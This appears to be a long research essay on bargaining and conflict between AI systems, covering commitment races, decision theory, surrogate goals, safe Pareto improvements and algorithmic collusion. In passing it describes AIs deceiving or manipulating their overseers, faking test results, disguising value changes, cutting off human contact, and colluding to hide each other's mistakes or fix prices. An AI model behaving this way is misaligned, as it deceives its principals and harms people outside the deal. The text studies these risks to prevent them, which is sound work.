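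The value handshake has a similar problem. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves will probably fear more capable systems, for much the same reasons people do, and will therefore avoid self-improvement. A joint successor strong enough to enforce a treaty on both its makers could be such a system. Its makers would have to solve the alignment problem before they could trust it. Salib accepts that some AIs might manage this.

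### Why wouldn't an aligned AI just ask?

An aligned AI that is unsure what its principal wants has strong reason to ask, especially before doing something irreversible. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that aligned AIs would fight a war that no principal would endorse only if an AI lacked some skill at cooperation or misunderstood its principal, and asking the principal failed to correct the problem.

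Misunderstanding is a danger because people are poor judges of conflict. Negotiators often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, even when some deal would be better for both. An AI that learns from their choices could mistake this error for a preference. The AI also has to know how its principal would want to approach a hard bargaining problem, something the principal may never have thought about.

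Sometimes the principal's answer comes too late to help. If a company chose an early design that other AIs can't inspect, then in a crisis its AI may truthfully report that a rival doesn't trust it. By then, the company may not have time to build a different AI.

Asking the principal also fails if the AI has already influenced the answer. Suppose an AI spends a year advising a president on how to deal with a rival power, and the president picks up a subtle mistake from it about when threats work. When the AI asks whether to commit to a threat, the president sincerely says yes. So the Center judges a conflict by what the principal would have endorsed on reflection when the AI first went into use, not by what the principal says when the AI asks.

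After a catastrophe, the principal may be dead or out of reach, and the AI will have to act on whatever it has understood. Events may also move too fast for people to intervene. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AIs serving different people would take on their conflicts and act on them faster than any human process could settle them. It also argues that no AI could arbitrate, because the people affected would not all accept it. That seems too strong, since people could agree on an AI arbitrator, much as companies name an arbitrator in a contract, though somebody would have to arrange this before the conflict began.

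### The production web

In 2021, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano argued online about whether new researchers should study how many AIs interact or how to align a single one. They started from Critch's story about companies that automate their management. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with each other in materials, construction and electricity. Eventually this "production web" can run without anyone outside it. Boards of directors find that meetings with their automated chief executives slow the companies down, so they hold fewer. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. The companies end up using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need but people do.

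Critch argued that each AI does roughly what its board asks, and that the boards' failure to bargain with each other causes the disaster. Christiano didn't accept that these AIs were aligned. He argued that an aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading. An AI that keeps the board happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board really wants is, in his view, a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

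Critch and Christiano were partly using the word "aligned" differently. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is unsafe to round "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned". Small shortfalls can compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano was willing to talk about degrees, but he thought the AIs in the story were far from aligned.

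Another participant described how a small flaw could lead two mostly aligned AIs to make the Earth uninhabitable. Each AI gives 90% of its weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources, and training has taught both to play Nash equilibria. The disaster happens if the only equilibrium is a ruthless race for resources. The participant added that an AI that chose its strategy by predicting what people would approve of would not play this way.

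Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much a company loses in competition by looking after people. Christiano thought it loses very little, estimating that someone who saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99% would still have about half their original share of the world after the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is simply proportional to saving, they would keep just over two-thirds.) Critch agreed about the long run but feared that companies which ignored human values could gain a larger advantage early on, and that others would then copy them.

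The researcher Carl Shulman expected reasonably good alignment to remove most of the risk, because he thought governments would step in. Aligned AI advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers that they and everyone else were about to die. He argued that these powers are few enough to make a deal and strong enough to enforce it, and that they have already avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single AI.

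Another participant described a war that requires neither reckless leaders nor badly misaligned AIs. Leaders hand military decisions to AIs that are brilliant at other things but bad at making these decisions. The AIs sincerely recommend hair-trigger commitments, and the war that follows moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that AIs powerful enough to be given such a role should be able to forecast the disaster. The participant answered that leaders might see the AIs succeed elsewhere and assume they were good at military decisions too. If leaders did recognize the weakness, it might be because researchers had already built good tests of how AIs handle conflict.

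That answer supports Critch's side better than the production web does. Nearly everything that goes wrong in the production web would go better if the AIs told their boards the truth. The AIs in the sudden war are honest but mistaken, and people can discover the mistake beforehand only by studying how AIs bargain.

Critch didn't want alignment researchers to change fields, but he argued that a newcomer could do more good by working on cooperation, because rich companies already have strong reasons to make AIs do what they want. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's own story the companies try to do this and fail. They agreed that a world better at making deals would handle most large dangers better. But Christiano thought that helping existing people and institutions coordinate was generally more valuable than technical research on how groups of AIs learn.

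### Shaping an AI that is already misaligned

If alignment fails, people may still be able to influence how readily an AI fights. They can't easily predict which goals a misaligned AI will learn in training, but they may be able to predict whether the training rewards harming others.

The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that each guard a vault and report on it to human overseers, who keep whichever AI scores higher. Suppose one is heading for 6 points and the other for 7. If the weaker AI can give up 1 point to make its rival lose 3, it wins by 5 to 4. This selection favours AIs that harm their rivals, whatever else they want. Similarly, someone watching human evolution might not have guessed what people would come to care about, but could have guessed that they would sometimes want to help or hurt each other.

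This influence has to come early, because once an AI has a goal of its own and behaves well only to get through training, rewards may no longer change what it wants. The spite also has to spread beyond the original rival to do much damage later. It is more likely to spread if the AI trains in several such contests, because "harm whoever I am facing" is a simpler rule than a separate grudge for each opponent.

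The Center is less hopeful about giving a misaligned AI subtler habits, such as caution about commitments. Its case for removing spite rests on how training tends to work rather than on experimental results. But the case is enough to show that reducing conflict might not require alignment, and removing spite could prevent outcomes worse than extinction.

### Can the research wait?

Kosoy also argued that people who have solved alignment can leave the design of cooperative AI to the AIs they already have. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs once these are aligned, coherent and well tested. These AIs would reflect on moral questions and change their values as a result.

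The Center accepts much of the case for waiting. It advises researchers to put aside questions that AI assistants could answer later and to think about how to use those assistants well. But some AIs may become misaligned beyond correction before they can help, and others may make a bad commitment before anyone asks them to study commitments.

People have also long disagreed about whether they can delegate this kind of question to an AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he was sceptical of any plan to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its makers couldn't answer, because if they don't know what would count as a correct method, they can't know that they have programmed one. Wei Dai, who has long written about decision theory, took nearly the opposite view. He would have an AI use its superhuman abilities to do philosophy first, looking for flaws in every theory before it relied on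 one. But he also sees a serious risk that the AI would do the philosophy badly. For instance, it might simulate another agent for too long and so give that agent a reason to commit to a harsh demand.

Waiting does little harm only if later AIs can undo what earlier ones did. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people may one day be able to choose their beliefs and preferences exactly, so that a zealot could choose to be certain of a religion forever. An AI that can rewrite itself could do something similar. Suppose an early AI binds itself and its successors never to accept less than 60 points out of 100 in a bargain. A successor could be much smarter and understand why this was a mistake, but still be unable to accept 50.

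This is a good reason to do some work before such commitments become possible, though it doesn't show that a lot of work is necessary. If early AIs avoided permanent commitments, they could leave most of the theory for later. But an AI in a commitment race may believe that waiting is too risky.

### Would a mistaken decision theory correct itself?

A clever AI with a bad theory of how to decide would not necessarily replace it with a good one, because it would judge any replacement by the theory it already has. Oesterheld (2019) notes in *Approval-directed agency* that causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both recommend switching to slightly different theories. An AI that starts with CDT would switch to what researchers call "son-of-CDT", which still differs from functional decision theory (FDT).

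Yudkowsky illustrated the difference in a 2018 discussion with the Ultimatum Game, in which one AI proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second AI follows a theory like FDT and refuses any offer below $9.99. If the first AI follows CDT, it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. It could build a successor that never offers more than $5, but it believes that its choice of successor can't affect a refusal policy the second AI adopts independently. It concludes that such a successor would get nothing, so it builds one that also offers $9.99. The second AI refuses lower offers because it predicts all of this.

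Michael Cohen, arguing with Yudkowsky, doubted that the other AI could define which later AIs count as a CDT follower's offspring. Another commenter suggested that the successor could hide its origins. Cohen also argued that the first superintelligent AI could prevent any dangerous rival from arising, and he was more than 99% confident that things would go well if that AI was aligned, even if it followed CDT. This reply is strong if one AI wins on Earth, but it is weaker if several AIs arrive together, and it doesn't help with distant agents that already exist.

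Training may also push AIs towards CDT, as it did with Kimi K2.6. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, the model answered each problem 16 times, and each answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15. Two players who both cooperated got 1 point each, and two who both defected got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. If 12 of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores about 0.47 and a defecting one scores 1.6. The training strengthens answers that beat the group's average, so it strengthens defection, even though every answer scores 0 once they all defect.

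This is normal behaviour for such algorithms. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in 2021 that one large family of them can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, in which every action is the best one given that the AI has that policy. Cooperating with a copy isn't ratifiable, because if the policy is to cooperate, the copy cooperates too, and defecting would then earn more. Kimi's training used a different kind of algorithm but had the same tendency.

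On the 130 DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. But the researchers chose a very simple setting in which the effect would take few resources to observe, and they think further training might easily reverse it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100. A commenter who had helped develop the test questions took the general trend away from CDT as a sign that AI companies aren't yet doing much training of the relevant kind.

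Commenters also debated whether the market would correct the problem. Companies want their agents to work together, and training that rewards a team's total score would favour cooperation and perhaps the decision theories that recommend it. Commercial pressure will therefore probably produce teamwork within a company. But son-of-CDT is enough for that, and customers don't pay for good relations with distant civilisations, so there is much less reason to expect commercial pressure to produce sound views on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) or acausal threats.

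### Possibility and probability

Rational AIs can clearly end up fighting even when both prefer peace, as the two AIs that each demanded 60 points did. Loyalty to their principals doesn't rule this out. Clifton and colleagues don't expect many people to dispute this. They compare it with the debate about misaligned AI, in which early writers had to show that misalignment was possible and later ones turned to the detailed reasons for expecting it.

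Most of the disagreement is about probabilities. Shulman and Critch both think AIs could race or blunder into disaster, but they differ on how likely this is if the AIs are reasonably well aligned. Nobody knows how long AIs will be able to fight but unable to prove their intentions, or how readily leaders will trust an AI's advice about war.

Experiments can't settle the dispute about decision theory, because they can show which theory AIs follow but not which one they should follow. Whether one mind can verify another may also be partly mathematical, and a proof could settle it.

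Disagreement about how much alignment work will help can change what people should work on. Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that powerful AIs will blunder into a catastrophic war if nobody tries to prevent it. One expects alignment work to remove nine-tenths of that risk, leaving 2%, while the other expects it to remove half, leaving 10%. The second person therefore sees five times as much risk left for work on bargaining to address. We can't yet tell from experiments whose estimate is better.

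## What would an AI that bargains well do differently?

An AI that bargains well would, to begin with, find more deals. In his list for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden suggests that AI negotiators, being cheap and fast, could handle disputes with more parties and more possible terms than people can. They might also float more proposals, because an AI could pass off an overgenerous offer as an error and so lose less bargaining power by making it. (This excuse would not work between AIs that can read each other's code.)

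But often both sides already know of several deals they could accept and disagree about which one to choose. Researchers have proposed ways for AIs to handle such disagreements, as well as preferences that would make AIs less inclined to fight.

### Refusing greedy offers some of the time

The flexible agents that Stastny and colleagues built accept several standards of fairness, so a stubborn partner gets its way. But an AI that refuses every offer it considers unfair gets nothing when it meets an AI that sincerely has a different idea of what is fair. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a middle course in which an AI accepts unfair offers at random, but just rarely enough that the other side doesn't gain by being greedy.

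Suppose A and B have 10 points to divide. A thinks 5 each is fair, but B proposes to keep 6. If A accepts with a probability just below 5/6, say 82%, B averages 4.92 points, slightly less than it would get by proposing an even split. If B tries to keep 8, A accepts with a probability just below 5/8. A can also lower its acceptance rate a little faster than this, so that B does worse the more it tries to keep.

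When B tries to keep 6 points, A averages 3.28, and together they average 8.2 of the 10 points. If each had insisted on its own standard, they would have got nothing. They don't have to agree about fairness, and A doesn't have to work out whether B is greedy or sincere.

A does have to go through with its refusals, though, and in a serious dispute a refusal can mean war. Suppose B would lose 100 points if the talks failed. A then needs

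6p − 100(1 − p) < 5,

which is true if p is below about 99%. So the worse failure would be for B, the less often A has to refuse. But one war in a hundred is still far too many if nobody would survive it.

The scheme also requires B to know A's policy before making an offer. AIs that can read each other's code can meet this requirement, and in principle distant agents that predict each other could too. The scheme has no effect on an AI that fixed its demand without considering how A would respond.

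### Making failure less harmful

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the usual method is to make conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as if it were as harmful as before.

Imagine two countries that send envoys to negotiate over a desert. Each envoy can demand the desert or hold back, and if both demand it, the countries go to war.

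| | B demands | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| A holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Nobody knows what the envoys will do. Before they leave, the two governments agree to keep their armies at home, so that a clash would be only a scuffle between border guards in which each country loses 1 point. They also instruct the envoys to negotiate exactly as if each country would still lose 5 points in a clash. The envoys therefore make the same choices they would have made before. If they would have reached a deal, they reach the same one, and if they would have clashed, each country loses 1 point instead of 5.

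The governments didn't have to estimate how likely a clash was or decide who deserved the desert, which is the main attraction of SPIs. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions each specify how to divide a prize, so two AIs that favour different solutions can't agree on a division. An SPI leaves their demands unchanged, fair or not, so neither side becomes easier to exploit by lowering its demands or makes a clash more likely by raising them.

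People have occasionally done something similar. Armies have let two champions fight in their place, and among the Plains peoples of North America, a warrior could win honour by "counting coup", for example by touching an enemy and getting away. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites both practices as precedents but warns of important differences. One obvious difference is that an army whose champion had lost could still attack, whereas the AIs in these proposals would have bound themselves to accept the result.

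### A decoy for threats

SPIs grew out of surrogate goals, which draw threats away from what an agent really values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's example of a harmless surrogate goal was preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Yudkowsky thought of a similar idea independently.

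Suppose an AI that protects a city gives in to 60% of the threats against the city and refuses the other 40%. Whenever it refuses, the threatener attacks and the city loses 100 points, so the expected loss from attacks is 40 points per threat.

Now suppose the city's leaders make the AI mind the platinum sphere slightly more than it minds an attack. Threatening to make the sphere now works slightly better than threatening the city, so the threatener switches. The AI still gives in about 60% of the time. When it refuses, the threatener makes a sphere, which the city's people don't care about. Apart from the concessions, which they were already making, the people's expected loss falls from 40 points to about zero.

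The threatener gets the same concessions as before, so it has no reason to object as long as making the sphere costs no more than an attack. (A real design would need a cheaper object, since this one would contain nearly 900 kg of platinum.) The AI also has to mind the sphere by the right amount. If it minds too little, the threatener goes back to threatening the city, and if it minds far too much, the AI concedes more than it used to.

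The harder problem is keeping the AI committed to its surrogate goal. Once the threats are only about spheres, the city's leaders will be tempted to tell the AI to stop giving in. If the threatener foresees this, it will never switch to spheres. Defenders of surrogate goals answer that the AI must commit to treating the new threats as seriously as the old ones, and that an AI that would drop this commitment once it became inconvenient should not be used.

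That answer works better for an AI acting alone than for one whose principal can overrule it. Finnveden lists as an open question whether surrogate goals can be credible while people are still in control. He also proposes giving current language models surrogate goals to see whether they try to keep those goals when they modify themselves or design successors.

Surrogate goals require no contact with the threatener, so they could also help against acausal threats. A distant threatener that models the AI accurately would find the surrogate goal and threaten that. But a threatener that knows only what AIs are like in general might miss it and threaten what the AI's principal really values.

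### Keeping the demands but changing the fight

Renegotiation changes what happens when agents' demands conflict, without changing the agents' goals. Suppose Alice demands 50% of a resource and Bob demands 80%, and each has committed to setting off a doomsday device if it doesn't get its share. They can't both get their share, so by default they destroy each other.

A renegotiation program first works out what its "default" program and the other side's program would do against each other. If they would reach a deal, it keeps that deal. If they would end in disaster and the other side is also willing to renegotiate, both switch to a less destructive contest, such as a limited battle or a simulated war whose result they have promised to honour. Suppose Alice demands 50% of a resource worth 100 points, Bob demands 80%, and each would lose 1,000 points if the doomsday devices went off. If they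 instead fight a simulated war for the whole resource, with an even chance of winning, each gets 50 points on average without either having lowered their demand.

Simply backing down would invite higher demands. DiGiovanni explains that a renegotiation program instead makes its offer only if the counterpart demands no more than the counterpart would have demanded from the default program. If Bob raises his demand to 90% because he sees that Alice renegotiates, he doesn't get the offer and faces the doomsday device again.

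*Update for readers* points out that renegotiation applies only to bargaining, whereas a new goal might have unwanted effects on the rest of an AI's behaviour. But Alice's renegotiation program needs a willing partner, while she might be able to adopt a surrogate goal on her own. Renegotiation would be especially hard for distant agents, who would each have to work out the result of the same imaginary contest separately and trust the other to honour it.

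### What the theorems guarantee

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer gave the first formal account of SPIs in 2022. In their model, players send representatives to play a game for them and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. The two main assumptions are that representatives never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way, even if the options have different names. The players can then replace a dangerous game with a milder one of the same structure and be sure that none of them will end up worse off.

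They also proved that finding SPIs is NP-complete under their assumptions, so no known method stays fast as the games grow, although small games may be easy.

A talk in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* describes later work that uses geometry to determine when a suitable replacement game exists, and looks for new abilities that would allow SPIs in more kinds of games. Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study SPIs that rely only on promises others can check by watching what happens. For example, players might promise not to use certain weapons. Or they might play a "token game", in which they first promise which real outcome will follow from each combination of moves, then announce moves that mean nothing in themselves. The countries in the desert dispute could play a token game instead of fighting a war. Nobody would have to read an AI's code, but there would still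 have to be some way to make the loser keep its promise.

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the argument for using SPIs. Sending a representative with an SPI is better than sending the same one without it, but that doesn't show that the best plan includes an SPI, because players have other options. If Alice thinks Bob will yield, for example, she might do better to tell her representative to demand everything than to give it a surrogate goal.

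DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) tries to close this gap. Its players have beliefs about each other and choose the program they expect to work best. For any program a player might choose, the three researchers construct a version that renegotiates and prove that, under their assumptions, the player expects to do at least as well with it. For example, if Alice's best plan is to demand everything, she can still demand everything and add renegotiation without expecting to do worse.

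When all the players switch, each is guaranteed at least its payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of two nations disputing a territory worth 100 points. Each would lose 50 points in a war. The efficient outcomes are the ways of dividing the whole territory, and the worst of these for either nation is to get none of it. So each nation is guaranteed at least 0 points and never ends up with −50.

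The two nations can avoid war without agreeing beforehand on what would replace it. Each nation's program submits a list of outcomes it would accept instead of war, and the programs choose an efficient one from the outcomes on both lists. Suppose each nation was going to submit an empty list. The first nation then adds every outcome in which it gets 0 points or more and the second gets exactly 0. This can only help the first nation, and it doesn't reward the second for being stubborn, except by sparing it the war. The second nation does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome on both lists is 0 points each, so the programs choose it.

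This is a poor result for two nations with 100 points to share, since they waste the whole territory. The guarantee prevents disaster but still allows this waste, and the researchers show that no stronger guarantee is possible under their assumptions. Each nation might be almost certain that the other will offer it everything as the fallback, and then neither would have a reason to list a compromise. Still, in a nuclear standoff where either side would rather give in completely than see everyone die, the guarantee would prevent the deaths.

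Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal also includes a procedure that guarantees this minimum if everyone uses it, but he didn't prove that each player would choose to use it.

The 2024 theorem assumes that players commit independently, know each other's payoffs, and can see exactly what the others have committed to. They must also hold certain beliefs about how players who refuse to renegotiate will behave. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may still hold when one side commits first, but it still has to check this. It also says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking, because the algorithm offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. *Update for readers* describes renegotiation programs as a proof of concept, which seems about right.

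### Would each side really take part?

AIs that expect an SPI to protect them may bargain less carefully, just as insured drivers may drive less carefully. In the earlier example of two AIs dividing 100 points, an AI that would lose 100 points in a clash had to be at least 87.5% sure that the other would yield before it demanded 60 instead of 40. If an SPI reduces the loss from a clash to zero, the AI needs to be only about 67% sure. An AI that is 75% sure will therefore raise its demand because of the SPI, and if the other side is not taking part in the SPI, the higher demand could lead to a real war.

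Counterparts will want some assurance against this. One possible standard is participation independence, under which an AI makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had stayed out of the SPI. Joining then leaves the counterpart in no worse a bargaining position than refusing would have. Under a second standard, foreknowledge independence, the AI makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would stay out.

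An AI can meet the first standard and fail the second. Suppose it demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would refuse. It doesn't react to what the counterpart does, but the prospect of protection has already raised its demand, and AIs that don't use SPIs will bear part of the risk. Some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but the Center on Long-Term Risk says the precise argument for it is unclear.

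A surrogate goal may work only if developers give it to the AI before the AI makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If developers set the demands first, knowing that threats will later target the surrogate goal instead of what they care about, they have much less to fear from demanding too much.

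It is also hard to prove what an AI would have demanded in a situation that never arose. A surrogate goal might make this easier. If a developer gives its AI such a goal and then leaves all the bargaining to the AI, counterparts may only need to verify that the AI's goal has changed.

Renegotiation programs deal with counterparts that join and then ask for more by denying them the fallback. They deal less well with AIs that stay out. Bob might guess that anyone who offers an SPI is afraid of war, and demand more from all such AIs. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé have to assume that Alice doesn't expect this. They argue that if Bob bargained harder against AIs that use SPIs, he would disqualify himself from Alice's fallback, which would defeat the purpose. This argument is persuasive if each side studies the other's program in detail, but less so if Bob looks only at whether Alice uses SPIs at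 all.

Alice may have a similar worry about her own image. An AI might refuse a less harmful form of conflict to show that it isn't afraid of the more harmful one. A post from late 2026 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* lists "signalling aggressiveness" as a reason an agent might opt out, along with the temptation to make higher demands and disagreement over which SPI to use.

Bob might have another reason to ignore every offer of an SPI. If he thinks he has to move first, responding to any commitment by Alice may look like weakness. DiGiovanni doesn't find this convincing. Learning about Alice's *demands* may reduce Bob's bargaining power, but it isn't clear why learning that she would rather hold a simulated war should reduce it.

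Choosing an SPI can become a bargaining problem too. If Alice is better at simulated naval battles and Bob at simulated tank battles, each will want to settle the dispute with the contest it expects to win. If both insist, they may end up fighting the real war. The lists in the 2024 paper partly solve this, since each side can keep pushing for its favourite contest and still be sure of its minimum.

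### Closing off the option by accident

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without special help. But it worries that early AIs, or the people in charge of them, will rule SPIs out before anyone has thought about them properly.

For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. But if a war between AIs killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. But the exception would need careful drafting, because a misaligned AI might describe some other change to its values as a surrogate goal, or deliberately cut off its contact with humans.

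Crude commitments could do the same damage. An AI bound to carry out every threat exactly as stated can't replace a real attack with a simulated one. The Center hopes to collect cases like these into a short checklist for AIs and their developers. It acknowledges that a checklist may not help much if the main danger is a general rush to commit first, which is hard to influence reliably.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, expects powerful AIs to be better placed than people to set up SPIs because they will be better at making commitments. In the meantime, people mainly have to preserve the ability of the AIs they influence to use SPIs and the willingness of other agents to join in. Early choices could destroy either one. He thinks both dangers are greater if AI companies pay little attention to SPIs and if AIs reason poorly about them.

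The plans are tentative, and the Center says it may well change its priorities after hearing from experts. For now, it wants companies to keep the option open where that takes little effort, and isn't asking them for expensive changes to training. That is reasonable because much of the theory is unsettled, and a company that hurried to build SPIs into its AI now might choose a version that gives other AIs a reason not to take part.

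### Removing spite

Techniques like these work better between AIs with suitable preferences. Finnveden lists four dispositions that would help AIs get along with other powerful agents: a lack of spite, diminishing returns to resources, a decision theory that favours cooperation, and "porous" values.

Spite narrows the bargaining range and also weakens the guarantee from renegotiation. That guarantee only ensures that a player does no worse than in the efficient outcome they like least. If Bob enjoys Alice's suffering, an outcome in which he owns everything and she suffers may be efficient, because any relief for her would make him worse off. The guarantee would then not rule out that outcome.

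Training that rewards relative scores could produce spite, as in the example of the two AIs guarding vaults. If an AI's reward is its own score minus its rival's, lowering the rival's score by a point is worth as much as earning one. The contest is then zero-sum, even if the task allows both to do well. The incentive for spite is weaker in larger groups. Suppose each of ten AIs gets its own score minus the average of all ten. Earning a point raises an AI's reward by 0.9, while lowering one rival's score by a point raises it by only 0.1.

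Relative scores create an incentive for sabotage when the AIs being compared act in a shared environment where one can damage another's work. They don't always create this incentive. For example, developers often have a model answer the same question many times and reward the answers that beat the average. If no answer can affect another's score, the model has nothing to gain from sabotage.

It is still a conjecture that AIs would become spiteful this way. Human sadism shows that a desire for others to suffer can arise without anyone designing it. Finnveden finds it plausible that training only on zero-sum games would make spite more likely, and he suggests comparing models trained that way with models that also played cooperative and mixed-motive games.

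There is better evidence that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior elsewhere. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and said that AIs should enslave humans, with up to half of answers misaligned. An AI that learned to sabotage rivals in training contests might similarly become harmful in other ways.

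A technique called inoculation prompting might limit this. Developers add an instruction during training that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. The model tends to behave badly less often than one trained without the instruction, perhaps because it had less reason to change its general character. But similar instructions can still bring the behaviour back, and the technique is untested against spite.

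Finnveden is wary of relying on fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the desired behaviour. It may correct an AI only in the kinds of situations its developers can present, which will not include conflicts between powerful AIs. He would rather find training methods that tend to produce AIs without spite. As a last resort, developers could train several models in different ways and use the one that does best on tests, though a model that knew what they were looking for might fake the results.

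A distant agent would also have more reason to cooperate with an AI that isn't spiteful, because nobody gains by serving the values of an agent that mainly wants others to lose. But an AI without spite may still make threats, since extortion may be profitable even for an AI that is indifferent to others.

### Wanting less of what is left

An AI has diminishing returns to resources if each extra unit is worth less to it than the last. Suppose two AIs, A and B, both value resources at the square root of their quantity. They dispute 100 units, and A has a 60% chance of winning a war over them. Even if fighting destroyed nothing, the war would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to A, the same as a guaranteed 36 units. It would be worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to B, the same as a guaranteed 16 units. Both would prefer any deal that gave A between 36 and 84 units and B the rest. If they valued every unit equally and fighting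 destroyed nothing, no deal could make both of them better off than fighting.

The same preference makes trade between distant civilisations more attractive, since each can give up resources that it values little. A misaligned AI with this preference would also lose less by leaving people some part of the universe.

But this preference may leave the AI's principal with less. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize. A values every unit equally, B values resources by their square root, and failing to agree is worth nothing to either. The Nash bargaining solution gives A two-thirds of the prize and B, which is more risk-averse, one-third. B may also be easier to threaten with the loss of its last resources, because it values those most.

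Porous values are, roughly, values that include something other agents can easily provide. An AI that badly wanted some small favour from distant civilisations would be easy to trade with. This is dangerous, because anyone who can easily grant the favour may also be able to threaten to withhold it.

### Caution about permanent commitments

An AI that avoids irreversible commitments until it understands them is less likely to commit to a demand that is incompatible with another agent's, and it can still use SPIs later. This also applies to distant agents, since an AI can commit to punishing them or giving in to them based on a poor guess about what they want.

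Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that delay can also be harmful, because some good deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. Suppose two groups each have an even chance of ending up in control of 100 units of resources, and each values any amount at its square root. Gambling on the outcome is worth 5 to each of them on average, while a promise to share equally is worth about 7.1. Both should therefore make that promise before they know who will win. Once one group has won, keeping everything is worth 10 to it, so it has no reason to agree.

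An AI may also have to adopt surrogate goals before it makes other commitments, so a rule against all early commitments would be too crude. A better rule might depend on what each commitment does. A mistaken promise to share, or to replace a war with something milder, is much less dangerous than a mistaken promise to punish anyone who offers less than 60%. Even a promise to share could go badly if the groups had misunderstood what they were dividing, so the AI should first check whether a reversible arrangement would work.

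### Openness to non-causal cooperation

Finnveden gives evidential decision theory (EDT) as an example of a helpful decision theory. EDT can favour cooperation with distant agents and with an AI's own copies, whether or not the AI's developers want that.

Nobody has worked out how decision theories affect an AI's willingness to use SPIs. The 2024 theorem assumes that players commit independently, but an AI that sees its own choice as evidence about the other's may not treat them as independent. If Alice believes Bob will be exactly as willing to renegotiate as she is, she has an extra reason to be willing. If she believes he will also be exactly as greedy as she is, she has a reason to moderate her demands, and they may never need the simulated war.

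The Center on Long-Term Risk would like to leave most of these questions to future AI research assistants. It also notes that the views about decision theory that earlier AIs, or their makers, happened to hold could affect whether later AIs want to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An AI that stays undecided between decision theories, and avoids commitments that only one of them would recommend, leaves its successors more room to cooperate.

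## Could making AIs better at cooperating harm people?

A deal can benefit everyone who makes it and still harm other people. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to double the price of bread, both owners profit at their customers' expense. The agreement is a Pareto improvement only if we ignore the customers. Many of the abilities that could help two AIs avoid a war, such as making binding promises and checking that the other side keeps them, would also help them run a cartel.

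Hammond and colleagues call it collusion when agents cooperate in settings where people want them to compete, such as markets. The victims may be outsiders or the AIs' own principals. AIs that fix bread prices for the two bakeries serve their principals well but hurt the customers. Two AIs that are supposed to check each other's work but agree to overlook each other's mistakes betray the people they work for. The bakers would approve of their deal, so it isn't enough to ask whether the principals would approve. We also have to ask whether a deal harms anyone who had no say in it. The coin toss between the two self-driving cars for the autobahn harmed no such person.

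### Sellers that never talk

Economists had evidence of collusion between machines before language models could set prices. In 2020, Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action earns. They learned to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually returning to the high price. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so few firms had reason to use them.

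Language models don't need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. If we call the cost of supplying the product $1, two firms would charge $1.47 if each chose its most profitable price given the other's, and a monopolist that owned both would charge $1.92. The agents could see all past prices but couldn't exchange messages. Nobody told them to cooperate or that their rival was a machine.

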